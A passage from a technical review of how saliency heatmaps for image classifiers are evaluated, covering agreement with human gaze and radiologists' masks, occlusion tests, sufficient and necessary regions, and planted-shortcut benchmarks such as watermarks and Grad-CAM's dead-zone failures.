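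| Map | Social | Describe | Social, centre removed | Describe, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN + LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT + LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| CNN + transformer | 74% | 61% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT + transformer | 57% | 48% | 52% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Average gaze on other photographs | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Outlines of the people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

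A score of 89% is less impressive when compared with the baselines in the last two rows. In the describe task, the average gaze on other photographs predicted gaze better than all four trained networks did, without using the photograph itself. In the social task, an outline of the people also predicted gaze better than the networks did. The networks still predicted gaze to some extent after the correction, so their maps contain information about the particular image. The correction also moved the ViT with an LSTM ahead of the CNN with an LSTM in the describe task.

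The best-scoring maps were also almost uniform. The LSTM decoders spread their attention over the equivalent of 195 of the image's 196 patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. Rank correlation cannot detect this difference because it uses only the order of the values. Two patches with weights of 0.0052 and 0.0050 give the same result as two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Thresholding these maps at half their maximum would probably highlight nearly the whole image.

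Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other scores, and the LSTM decoders did best on all of them, so the ranking of decoders does not depend on a single score. However, all the maps compared were attention weights, which may not show which parts of the image determined the caption.

### Agreement with radiologists

In *Is our attention misplaced?* (January 2026), Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle compared classifiers' heatmaps with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays and mammograms. They trained a ResNet50 and a vision transformer to separate healthy images from those with disease. They computed heatmaps with occlusion for the ResNet50 and attention rollout for the transformer, and thresholded both kinds at 0.5. Their agreement score is the fraction of pixels that the heatmap and the radiologists' markings either both include or both leave out.

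| Network and images | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, chest X-rays | 70.40% | 88.07% |
| Vision transformer, chest X-rays | 77.40% | 94.72% |
| ResNet50, mammograms | 90.26% | 94.85% |
| Vision transformer, mammograms | 95.53% | 96.96% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that both networks agree well with radiologists and that the transformer agrees better. The score cannot support either conclusion, because most of the matching pixels may be ones that neither the heatmap nor the radiologist marked.

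Suppose a lesion covers 2% of an image. The networks' images have 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, so the mask marks about 1,004 of them and leaves 49,172 unmarked. An empty heatmap disagrees with the mask on the 1,004 marked pixels and matches it on all the others:

agreement = 49,172 / 50,176 = 98%

This is higher than any agreement in the table, for a heatmap that highlights nothing. In general, if the mask covers a fraction g of the image, the heatmap highlights a fraction s, and the two overlap on a fraction o, then

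agreement = 1 − (g + s − 2o)

An empty heatmap scores 1 − g. Another heatmap scores higher only if more than half of its highlighted area lies inside the mask. The next table applies the formula to the same lesion.

| Heatmap | Area highlighted | Agreement | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0% | 98% | 0 |
| Small patch that misses the lesion | 1% | 97% | 0 |
| Large patch that misses the lesion | 10% | 88% | 0 |
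| Whole lesion and some tissue around it | 8% | 94% | 0.25 |

Two heatmaps that miss the lesion completely can score as far apart as 88% and 97%. The only heatmap here that includes the lesion scores lower than an empty one. The transformer's agreement could be higher only because fewer pixels in its rollout maps exceeded the threshold.

Healthy images make the problem worse because their masks are empty, so an empty heatmap scores 100% on them. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that Zhu and colleagues report imply that about a third of the chest X-rays and half of the mammograms in the test sets showed disease. An empty heatmap would therefore beat the transformer's 94.72% on chest X-rays unless the marked area averaged more than about 16% of the image in patients with disease. For mammograms, the corresponding figure is about 6%. The marks on the chest X-rays are boxes, which can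 be large, so an empty heatmap might not score higher there. But the study has no such baseline, and without one the agreement figures do not show that either network used what the radiologists marked.

The problems with the heatmap comparison don't affect the accuracy results, although the two networks also had different pre-training. Scoring only the images with disease, using IoU or the two coverage scores, would fix the main fault in the agreement measure, but the heatmaps would still come from occlusion for one network and rollout for the other.

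### Findings that depend on the heatmap method

Muzellec and colleagues found that heatmaps differed far more between attribution methods applied to the same network than between networks trained from different random starting points and analyzed with the same method. A difference between two networks' heatmaps is therefore hard to interpret if it appears with only one method, and harder still if a different method was used for each network.

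| Finding | Heatmap methods behind it | Evidence without the networks' heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNets depend more on the background | None; Grad-CAM did not show it | Noise and grey backgrounds |
| Ships and birds depend more on the background than other classes | Grad-CAM | Noise |
| More accurate networks agree less with ClickMe maps | Plain and smoothed gradients | Partly hidden animals |
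| Harmonizing raises agreement with people | Gradients; rollout showed no gain | Partly hidden animals |
| LSTM decoders match gaze better than transformer decoders | Attention weights | None |
| Transformers agree better with radiologists than ResNets | Rollout for one, occlusion for the other | None |

Experiments that changed the image give some support to the first four findings, though they used different networks and images and did not all measure the same kind of reliance. Plain and smoothed gradients are closely related, so the ClickMe trade-off has not been tested broadly across attribution methods.

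Researchers can also make a heatmap match human attention more closely without changing the classifier. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, adjusted how Grad-CAM-style maps combine a network's activations and gradients to make the maps as similar to human gaze as possible. For two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, the new maps looked more like human attention but did worse on faithfulness tests that delete or insert the highlighted areas.

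## How are mechanisms inside the heatmap told apart from those outside it?

A mechanism is inside the heatmap if the pixels it uses are in the region the heatmap highlights at a stated threshold, and outside if they are elsewhere. Overlap scores can't show whether a mechanism is inside or outside, so a researcher has to hide parts of the image and record how the classifier responds. There seems to be no established procedure for doing this with both a heatmap and an annotation mask, but one is easy to assemble from existing tests.

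### Four areas of an image

The heatmap region and the annotation mask divide an image into four areas. The table shows which area each part of the toy classifier's lake photograph falls in when the threshold is 15% of each map's maximum.

| Area | Occlusion map | Shapley map |
|---|---|---|
| Required and highlighted | wing | head, wing |
| Required but not highlighted | head | none |
| Highlighted but not required | none | water |
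| Neither | water, tag | tag |

The toy classifier has one mechanism that carries evidence from the wing and another that carries evidence from the head or the water. With the occlusion map, only the wing mechanism is inside the heatmap. The Shapley map puts both inside, but the second mechanism can work from the water, which isn't a required feature, so being inside the heatmap doesn't make a mechanism acceptable.

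Some mechanisms lie partly inside the heatmap. If a heatmap highlights only a bird's eye, a mechanism that responds to the outline of the whole head uses pixels both inside and outside the highlighted area.

### Keeping and removing areas

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the full image.
2. Keep one area visible, hide everything else and run the classifier again. Do this for each area.
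3. Hide one area, keep everything else visible and run the classifier again. Do this for each area.
4. Hide the areas in pairs.

The researcher records both the score and the decision each time. Four areas can be visible or hidden in only 16 combinations, so running them all is practical. The next table gives the results of steps 2 and 3 for the occlusion map, whose region is the wing alone. The full image scores 5, and the classifier needs a score of 4 to answer "bird".

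| Area | Only this area visible | Only this area hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wing (required and highlighted) | 2, not bird | 3, not bird |
| Head (required but not highlighted) | 3, not bird | 5, bird |
| Water and tag (neither) | 3, not bird | 5, bird |

The wing alone scores 2 and everything but the wing scores 3, so neither the inside nor the outside of the heatmap is enough by itself to give "bird". Something outside the heatmap must therefore matter, but hiding the head doesn't change the score, and neither does hiding the water and the tag. Someone who stopped at step 3 would not know where the missing evidence was. Step 4 locates it by hiding the head, the water and the tag together, which lowers the score to 2.

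Hiding a whole area at once also deals with substitutes inside that area, such as a bird's two eyes, but it doesn't show which part mattered. The area that is neither required nor highlighted is usually the largest and may contain the whole background. If it matters, the researcher has to divide it further. In the toy example, hiding the head and the tag leaves the score at 5, while hiding the head and the water lowers it to 2, which identifies the water as the part that mattered.

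### Substitutes and partners

A single number summarises how two parts of an image work together. If u is the score and A and C are the two parts, their interaction is

I(A, C) = u(all) − u(without A) − u(without C) + u(without both)

For the head and the water, the interaction is 5 − 5 − 5 + 2 = −3. If the two parts contributed independently, the loss from removing both would equal the sum of the separate losses, and the interaction would be zero. Here, removing either part alone causes no loss, but removing both causes a loss of 3. A negative interaction means the parts substitute for each other, and a positive one means they depend on each other.

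The interaction can distinguish classifiers that a heatmap can't. In the table below, the first two rules have the same occlusion map for the lake photograph, and all the rules except the second have the same Shapley map.

| Rule for the score | Head hidden | Water hidden | Both hidden | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × max(H, B) + 2 × W | 5 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 + 2 × W | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.5 × H + 1.5 × B + 2 × W | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
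| 3 × min(H, B) + 2 × W | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The score and the decision can have different interactions. Suppose the bird is on a lawn with no water in view. The head then adds 3 points and the wing adds 2, whether or not the other is visible, so their interaction in the score is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0. But the decision needs both parts, because neither reaches the threshold of 4 alone. If "bird" counts as 1 and "not bird" as 0, the interaction in the decision is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

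Real networks seem to differ in how they combine parts. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li distinguish compositional networks, which use several parts together, from disjunctive ones, which can use alternative parts. They compared networks by counting partial explanations over a whole dataset and found that transformers and ConvNeXt were more compositional.

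### Evidence that survives without the heatmap region

Removing the pixels a heatmap highlights often lowers a classifier's confidence only slightly. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports this test for four networks that classify defect patterns on silicon wafers. Removing the 10% of pixels the heatmap ranked highest lowered a small vision transformer's confidence by 0.49 on average, but a ResNet's by only 0.05. Removing the top 20% lowered the ResNet's confidence by 0.14. Most of what the ResNet needed was still available elsewhere in the image, either because other pixels could substitute for the highlighted ones or because the heatmap had marked the wrong pixels.

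Evidence can also reach the decision through a path inside the network that the heatmap doesn't show. *Deciding Without Pointing* (2026) examines a model that judges whether a photographed object has a defect. The model's decision head assigns attention weights to 256 image tokens, and these weights can be displayed as a heatmap. Within the object, this heatmap ranks defective pixels below sound ones more often than not, with an AUC of 0.289 on one collection of photographs and 0.373 on another, where 0.5 is chance. Hiding all 256 image tokens from the head's attention changed no decision at the default threshold. The information reaches the decision through summary vectors, which earlier layers fill while they process the request.

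So this model's decision barely uses the attention that the map displays, in either its bright or its dark areas. Hiding pixels in the photograph could not have shown this, because it removes their evidence from every route at once. The attention in the earlier layers matches the marked defects much better, with an AUC of 0.863. However, *Deciding Without Pointing* adds that this match is not evidence that the decision uses those positions.

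### Sufficient regions that mean nothing to people

The four-area test starts from a given heatmap. Another approach is to search the image for sufficient regions first and then see which areas they fall in. Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels S that satisfy

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

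Here f_c is the classifier's confidence in class c, x_S is the image with all pixels outside S masked, and τ is a chosen threshold such as 0.99. Their search repeatedly removes the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least. The pixels that remain longest are the ones the confidence depends on most, given what the search has already removed.

The researchers applied this to CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, and kept the last 5% of each photograph's pixels. The resulting images look like scattered coloured dots. The table shows how well networks and people classified them.

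| Who classified the images | Visible pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A ResNet18 | all | 95.2% |
| The same kind of network | 5%, chosen at random | 10.1% |
| The ResNet18 used for the search | 5%, chosen by the search | 94.8% |
| A second ResNet18, trained the same way | the same 5% | 25.8% |
| Four people | 5%, chosen by the search | 19.2% |

Carter and colleagues say a classifier overinterprets when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions with no features that are meaningful to people. The networks they tested were slightly more confident on subsets containing 5% of an image's pixels than on the full images. The people in the study saw only images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently, and would have scored 10% by guessing.

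Carter and colleagues conclude that these dots are valid statistical patterns in the collection, not just a quirk of one network. New networks trained only on the 5% subsets reached about 95% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, and this also worked when a network of a different design had chosen the pixels. The conclusion may be too strong, because the pixels were chosen using a network that had seen the whole image. Their positions could therefore reveal the class even if the pixels themselves contained little information. Networks trained on random 5% subsets, where the positions give no such hint, reached about 51%. This is still far better than guessing, so sparse pixels do contain a good deal of real evidence.

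On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed about 9% of an image's pixels on average to be 90% confident. Many of these pixels were outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table around it; for a giant panda, they included bamboo; and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Across 1,000 images, they clustered near the image borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

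The plate and the table show that evidence outside the required feature can be enough for "pizza", but the pizza may be enough too. Testing that requires keeping the pizza visible and hiding its surroundings. The location of the surviving pixels also depends on the search. In one CIFAR-10 network, they gathered along the bottom border only because of how the search broke ties, and a second search method found different subsets, mostly along the edges. All of these subsets were sufficient, so the subset found by one search isn't the only evidence the network could use.

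### Several sufficient regions in one image

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for several sufficient regions in each image. They divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence. The 49 patches have about 560 trillion combinations, which would take almost 18,000 years to test at a thousand per second. The researchers therefore used beam search, which starts from the highest-scoring patches of a heatmap, adds one patch at a time and keeps only the most promising combinations at each step.

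About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, or roughly a fifth of the image. The paper gives conflicting summaries of how many separate regions a typical photograph has. With the widest search, one summary gives an average of 1.87 regions with no patches in common, and two as the most common number. In the other, 79% of the photographs had only one such region and 18% had two or more, or 31% if two regions could share a patch. The search doesn't test every combination, so the true numbers may be higher.

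Shitole and colleagues represent the result as a rule in which any one of several combinations is enough. The toy classifier's rule for the lake photograph is

(wing and head) or (wing and water)

Only the first combination meets the requirement. A structured attention graph displays such rules. It shows up to three sufficient regions at the top and, below each one, how the confidence falls as patches are removed. One graph explains why the network labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". The network had mistaken a fence for a cart. Its confidence was 52% from the fence alone and more than 83% from the fence and its reflection, but the reflection was not enough by itself.

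In a user study, 60 students saw two versions of a photograph with different parts hidden and predicted which would get the higher score. Students with a graph got 8.6 out of 10 questions right, while those with a Grad-CAM map got 5.3 and those with another heatmap got 5.4, hardly better than guessing. The graph had an advantage because it shows the network's confidence for partly hidden versions of the same photograph. A single heatmap leaves out this information about which parts can replace each other and which work together.

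Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, require the regions to be completely separate. They call them minimal sufficient views and find them with a greedy search:

1. Divide the visible part of the image into 16 pieces.
2. Hide the piece whose removal changes the score least, then divide what is left into 16 smaller pieces and repeat.
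3. Stop when hiding that piece would change the label. What remains is one view.
4. Remove this view from the original image. If the rest still gets the same label, search it for another view.

For a photograph of a cat, a ResNet-101 had six views, each enough for it to classify the image as "Egyptian cat". They included an eye with the stripes beside it, each ear, and the stripes on the body. Views can also include areas outside the object. In a network that detects cars, one of the three views behind a detection combined part of the car with the car next to it, and another combined the bottom of the car with the road.

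Images with more views were more likely to be labelled correctly. Accuracy was 53.8% for ImageNet photographs with one view, 80.8% for those with two and 93.7% for those with ten or more. Across several networks, a higher average number of views also went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The first pattern probably arises partly because easy photographs have many views. Photographs labelled "pizza" with more than five views were typical pizzas with sauce and toppings, while those with one view included plain pizzas and things that weren't pizza. Neither pattern shows that people would accept the views, since a network could be accurate because it has many shortcuts that lead to the same label.

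Requiring that views not overlap can make the search miss an alternative. Both of the toy classifier's sufficient regions contain the wing. After the search finds and removes one region, the rest of the lake photograph is no longer classified as "bird", so the search returns only one view. The head and the water are interchangeable at the second step, so whether this view meets the requirement depends on how the program breaks the tie.

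*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same kind of overlap in a real network. In a photograph of someone standing in front of a bus, the rear tyre alone is sufficient for "bus", while the front tyre is sufficient only together with a small piece of the rear one. The paper defines each pixel's responsibility as 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest sufficient region that contains it, or 0 if there is no such region. Applied to the four parts of the lake photograph, this gives 1/2 each to the wing, the head and the water, and 0 to the tag. The map includes every part that belongs to some sufficient region, but it doesn't distinguish the wing, which is in both regions, from the head and the water, which are in one each.

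### Sufficient, necessary and complete

So far a region has been necessary if hiding it changes the label. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a definition based on the score. Let f_S be the average score when region S keeps its original pixels and the rest takes values from a reference distribution, such as other plausible images. Let f_rest be the average when S takes those values and everything else stays, and f_∅ the average when nothing stays. For a small tolerance ε,

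S is sufficient if |f(x) − f_S(x)| ≤ ε

S is necessary if |f_rest(x) − f_∅(x)| ≤ ε

A region is necessary in this sense if hiding it leaves the classifier with no useful evidence, which is a stricter condition than a change of label. In the toy classifier, a blank image scores 0 points, hiding the wing leaves 3, and hiding both the head and the water leaves 2. With a tolerance of 1, neither region is necessary, although hiding either one changes the label. The smallest necessary region contains the wing, the head and the water.

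The researchers searched for sufficient and necessary regions in brain CT scans that a ResNet18 had classified as showing a haemorrhage. In the scans they show, the sufficient regions covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, because one was enough for the classifier. The necessary regions contained at least part of every haemorrhage. Hiding all the haemorrhages in one scan lowered the score to about 0.64, the score of an average image. With a cut-off of 0.5, the label would still be "haemorrhage", so checking the label alone would reveal no effect.

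If radiologists outlined every haemorrhage in a scan, their mask would match the classifier's necessary region well but its sufficient region poorly. On 20 scans and 100 photographs of smiling faces, common heatmap methods such as integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM often highlighted sufficient regions at some threshold, but none identified small necessary regions.

The smile example also shows that whether a region counts as necessary depends on what replaces its pixels. The mouth was the sufficient region, but when the researchers removed it and let a generative model fill the gap, the model drew another smile because the surrounding cheeks and eyes still belonged to a smiling face. Half of the new faces stopped smiling only when the researchers also removed the dimples and eyes.

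A complete description of a decision requires all the sufficient regions. In research on classifiers with explicit logical rules, the complete reason for a decision is the statement that at least one sufficient reason holds. For the lake photograph, this is the two-part rule given above, which shortens to "wing and (head or water)". *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* also mentions this research's finding that a minimal region whose removal changes the decision contains at least one part of every sufficient region. Otherwise, a sufficient region would survive intact. The sufficient regions {wing, head} and {wing, water} therefore determine the necessary ones, {wing} and {head, water}, and vice versa. This relationship can fail in real networks, because showing more of an image sometimes changes the label back.

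### Newer searches and what they cost

Finding the smallest sufficient region is intractable in general, as Chockler and colleagues prove for their definition. Practical methods look for a small region instead, and usually return only one.

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) uses delta debugging, a technique programmers use to reduce an input that crashes a program to the few parts that cause the crash. The method divides the parts into two groups and tries to discard each group. If the label stays the same without a group, the search continues with what is left. If it can discard neither group, it divides the parts into smaller groups. It stops when discarding any single remaining part would change the label.

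On the lake photograph, the search result depends on the order of the parts. If the first two groups are {head, wing} and {water, tag}, the search can discard only {water, tag} and returns the head and the wing. If they are {head, tag} and {wing, water}, it discards {head, tag} and returns the wing and the water. The classifier would seem to meet the requirement in the first case and fail it in the second.

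DD-CAM searches over a network's internal units rather than pixels. In a convolutional network, these units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Switching one off removes a detector everywhere in the image, which is closer to isolating a mechanism than hiding a region is. In a vision transformer, the units are the patch tokens that enter the last block, and the method always keeps the class token. By then the class token has already collected information from the whole image, so finding that a few patch tokens are sufficient doesn't show that the corresponding image patches would be.

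For networks whose last layer adds up the contributions of the feature maps, Khadka and colleagues test the maps in a single pass and say the result has the same guarantee. It doesn't if some maps count against the class. Suppose three maps add 1, 2.5 and −3 to a class's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 0.5. Removing the first map would change the lead to −0.5, and removing the second would change it to −2, so the search keeps both. It then discards the third. But the second map alone now gives a lead of 2.5, so the first is no longer needed. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would fix this.

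Khadka and colleagues also compared their heatmaps with radiologists' boxes on 1,000 chest X-rays. On average, the highlighted region covered 69% of the boxed area, compared with 20% for Grad-CAM. Only 31% of the highlighted region was inside the boxes, so most of it was highlighted but not required. These figures only measure area, so the removal test is needed to check whether the network's label depends on the part outside the boxes.

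Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, adjust a mask gradually instead of discarding pieces. Their method, SEAMS, minimises

loss = E‖g(A(x̃)) − g(x)‖² + λ × α

Here g is the output to preserve, for example the probability of the class. The image x̃ shows the original pixels where the mask leaves them visible and a mixture of a distorted copy and a blurred copy elsewhere. A is a random change such as cropping or rotation, and E averages over these changes. The budget α limits how much of the image can stay visible, and λ sets the penalty for a larger budget.

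When only the top 10% of pixels stayed visible and a separate method filled in the rest, a vision transformer gave the original class an average probability of 74%. With the best of the other heatmaps, the average was 56%. Trędowicz and colleagues caution that their masks are sufficient only with their method's own filling. The test with a different filling suggests that much, but not all, of the evidence is in those pixels.

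The masks for two networks, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, overlapped little. When the target was the class probability, their average IoU was 0.13, compared with about 0.6 for repeated runs on the same network. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that different architectures often rely on different evidence. The repeated runs rule out random variation in the search as the explanation, but it's still possible that both networks could use either region and that the search settles on whichever best meets its objective for each. Giving each network the other's mask would test this, as Carter and colleagues did with their CIFAR-10 subsets.

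In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) also start from the problem that a network learns many decision rules, any one of which may be enough to classify a given image. They train a small network to draw masks that preserve both the classifier's label and its activations in several layers. This should make the mask less likely to settle on a region that gives the right label through a different mechanism.

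All these searches take much longer than computing an ordinary heatmap. The times in the table come from different graphics processors, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | What it returns | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, as timed by Khadka and colleagues | a heatmap | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| DD-CAM | one set of internal units | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Minimal sufficient views, 16 pieces | separate regions | 8.5 |
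| Beam search for structured attention graphs, widest setting | several regions, which may overlap | 28 |
| SEAMS, 500 steps | one mask | 49 |

At 28 seconds each, 50,000 photographs would take one processor about 16 days. Kawano and colleagues need only half a second per image when they use 4 pieces instead of 16. The views are then larger and fewer, but their number still predicts accuracy. SEAMS takes about 5 seconds per image with 50 steps, and its masks do better on the 10% test than after 500 steps because a longer search leaves fewer pixels in the ranking. The four-area test needs no search and at most 16 runs of the classifier, so it makes sense to run it first and search only the images where an area outside the heatmap or the mask matters.

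### From regions to named parts

Sufficient regions are easier to compare with a requirement if they have names. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* describes a method in which people label the parts in a small number of photographs, and a program transfers the labels to other photographs by matching the features that a network computes for them. The program labelled about 84% of image segments correctly, averaged over 158 classes. Each sufficient region then becomes a short list such as "head, wing, beak". If the list includes a required part, a person can check it against the requirement without looking at the image.

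A second program summarises the lists for a whole class. It picks the list that holds for the most photographs, sets those photographs aside, and repeats this with the rest. Each photograph is therefore counted only under the first list that fits. If "head, wing" and "wing, background" are both sufficient for a photograph, the less common list isn't counted for it. A classifier could then seem to need the head in photographs where the background would be enough instead. To check a requirement, one should look at the unsummarised lists for each photograph.

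The background is one of the labels for the bird photographs, but the researchers left it out of rules about how parts are arranged, such as "head above body", because they found that it gave no meaningful insight. They report that leaving it out lowered the share of photographs the rules could explain. When checking whether a classifier relies on required features, it is best to start with the rules that mention the background.

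## Do heatmaps find the evidence when we know what it is?

When a heatmap and an annotation mask disagree on an ordinary photograph, the classifier may be relying on the wrong region, or the heatmap may be misrepresenting what the classifier uses. To tell which, researchers can alter the images or the network so that the classifier must use a certain region, or cannot use it, and then check whether the heatmap reflects this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, notes that a planted shortcut provides a known answer about what a model relies on, while human annotation alone does not.

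### Forcing a classifier to use a region

Adding a watermark to every photograph of one class doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, because the network can learn to recognise the object instead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021). A network trained on it could classify the images well from either the background or the animal alone.

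They solve this by first making the original labels unreliable. They keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so a classifier that uses only the original content has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). They then alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive. A network whose accuracy is above this limit must be using the alteration. With r = 0.5 the limit is 50%, and the chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right by luck is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

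The region counted as correct must include every place an alteration could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by the empty strip at the top. A heatmap that highlights the empty strip is then correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern, with r = 0.5. For each network, they used one of five image alterations: a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a strip with shifted colours, a strip with random pixels, or a watermark. About 70% of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, they measured the share of the heatmap inside the altered region, which they expected to be close to 100%.

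None of the five attribution methods came close consistently. The methods were plain gradients, noise-averaged gradients, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's output on partly hidden images. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69%, but a uniform heatmap would have averaged 40%, because that was the average fraction of the image covered by the altered region. The results also depended on the alteration. Heatmaps often located a watermark better when its presence was the evidence than when its absence was.

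The researchers also tracked the share during training, as the networks came to rely more on the alteration, and varied how visible the alteration was. The share rose consistently with accuracy only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP was also better at finding large watermarks than small ones, which is unfortunate because people need the most help with artefacts they can't easily see.

When r is above 0.5, the original content is also useful, and the right answer becomes a range. Suppose r = 0.8 and the network is always right. Its accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the altered region alone, at most 0.8 with the rest of the image alone, and 1 with both. The Shapley value of the altered region is then at least

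½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

and that of the rest is at most ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15. The altered region should therefore get at least 70% of the total. Many of the heatmaps fell outside the permitted range, including some from SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values.

A target of 100% is probably too strict for some of the alterations. A network can tell that the centre of a photograph has been dimmed by comparing it with the border. The border alone carries no information about the label, but it helps the network interpret the centre, so a faithful heatmap could highlight both. The accuracy argument is also about labels, whereas the heatmap divides up a score. If a watermark adds 10 points to the score and the shape of a beak adds or subtracts 1, the watermark decides every label, but the beak still affects the score. These objections are weaker for a watermark,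 because a network can recognise its pixels without the rest of the image, and most methods did poorly even there.

### Cutting a region off from the decision

The opposite test prevents the network from using a region of the image. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau modified a VGG16, an older convolutional network whose last feature maps have 14 rows of cells. They permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the layers that make the decision. Each remaining cell draws on a wide area of the image, so the network still receives information from most of the photograph, but the bottom 54 of its 224 rows of pixels cannot affect any class score. The trained network chose the right one of 1,000 classes 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the modification.

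The researchers then made test images with two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the dead zone at the bottom. For each heatmap, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the dead zone and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct heatmap would score 0, and a uniform one about 0.49.

| Method | Images made from two photographs | Images from a generative model |
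|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| AblationCAM | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| XGradCAM | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| EigenCAM | 0.52 | 0.56 |

All these methods are variants or close relatives of Grad-CAM, and all except HiResCAM highlighted an object that could not have influenced the decision. This happened because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of the gradients over all its cells. The next table shows an invented feature map with four cells, the lower two of which cannot influence the decision. The average gradient is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2, and Grad-CAM multiplies every cell by 2, including the lower two.

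| Cell | Gradient | Detector's response | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Upper right | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Lower left, cut off | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Lower right, cut off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The brightest cell in the Grad-CAM map does not affect the decision. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, so a cell with zero gradient always gets zero.

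Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyze a simple network with random weights whose decision layer ignores the lower half of the feature maps. They prove that if the network has more than 20 detectors, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive even in the ignored half, wherever the image isn't completely black. Their lower bound on this value is proportional to the overall size of the pixel values in the image patch, so it is higher for brighter patches. The proof covers only untrained networks, which is why they needed the experiment.

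This fault doesn't affect every network. A ResNet averages each of its last feature maps over all the map's cells and passes the averages to a linear layer. Every cell in a map therefore has the same gradient, so replacing the gradients with their average loses nothing. Grad-CAM still failed to find the altered regions consistently in Zhou and colleagues' ResNets, so it must have other faults.

### A watermark that means something and one that doesn't

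If a heatmap highlights a watermark, the network may be using the watermark as a shortcut, or the watermark may simply stand out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs to test which explanation is right. They trained networks on three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had one, so it carried no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks.

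The networks trained on confounded images used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similarly confounded test images but 0.79 when half of each class had a watermark. Networks trained on balanced images stayed at about 0.89 on both test sets.

The researchers then computed heatmaps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They took absolute values and divided the average on the watermark by the average over the whole image. The table shows this ratio for watermarked photographs of cats.

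| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, small number added | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, positive and negative separate | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (no classifier) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the same pixels had ratios of about 1.0 to 1.2. With it, they were bright in every column, and brightest for the networks trained without watermarks. An edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a classifier, gave a similar ratio. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps depend far more on how much a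 feature stands out (its salience) than on whether it is informative.

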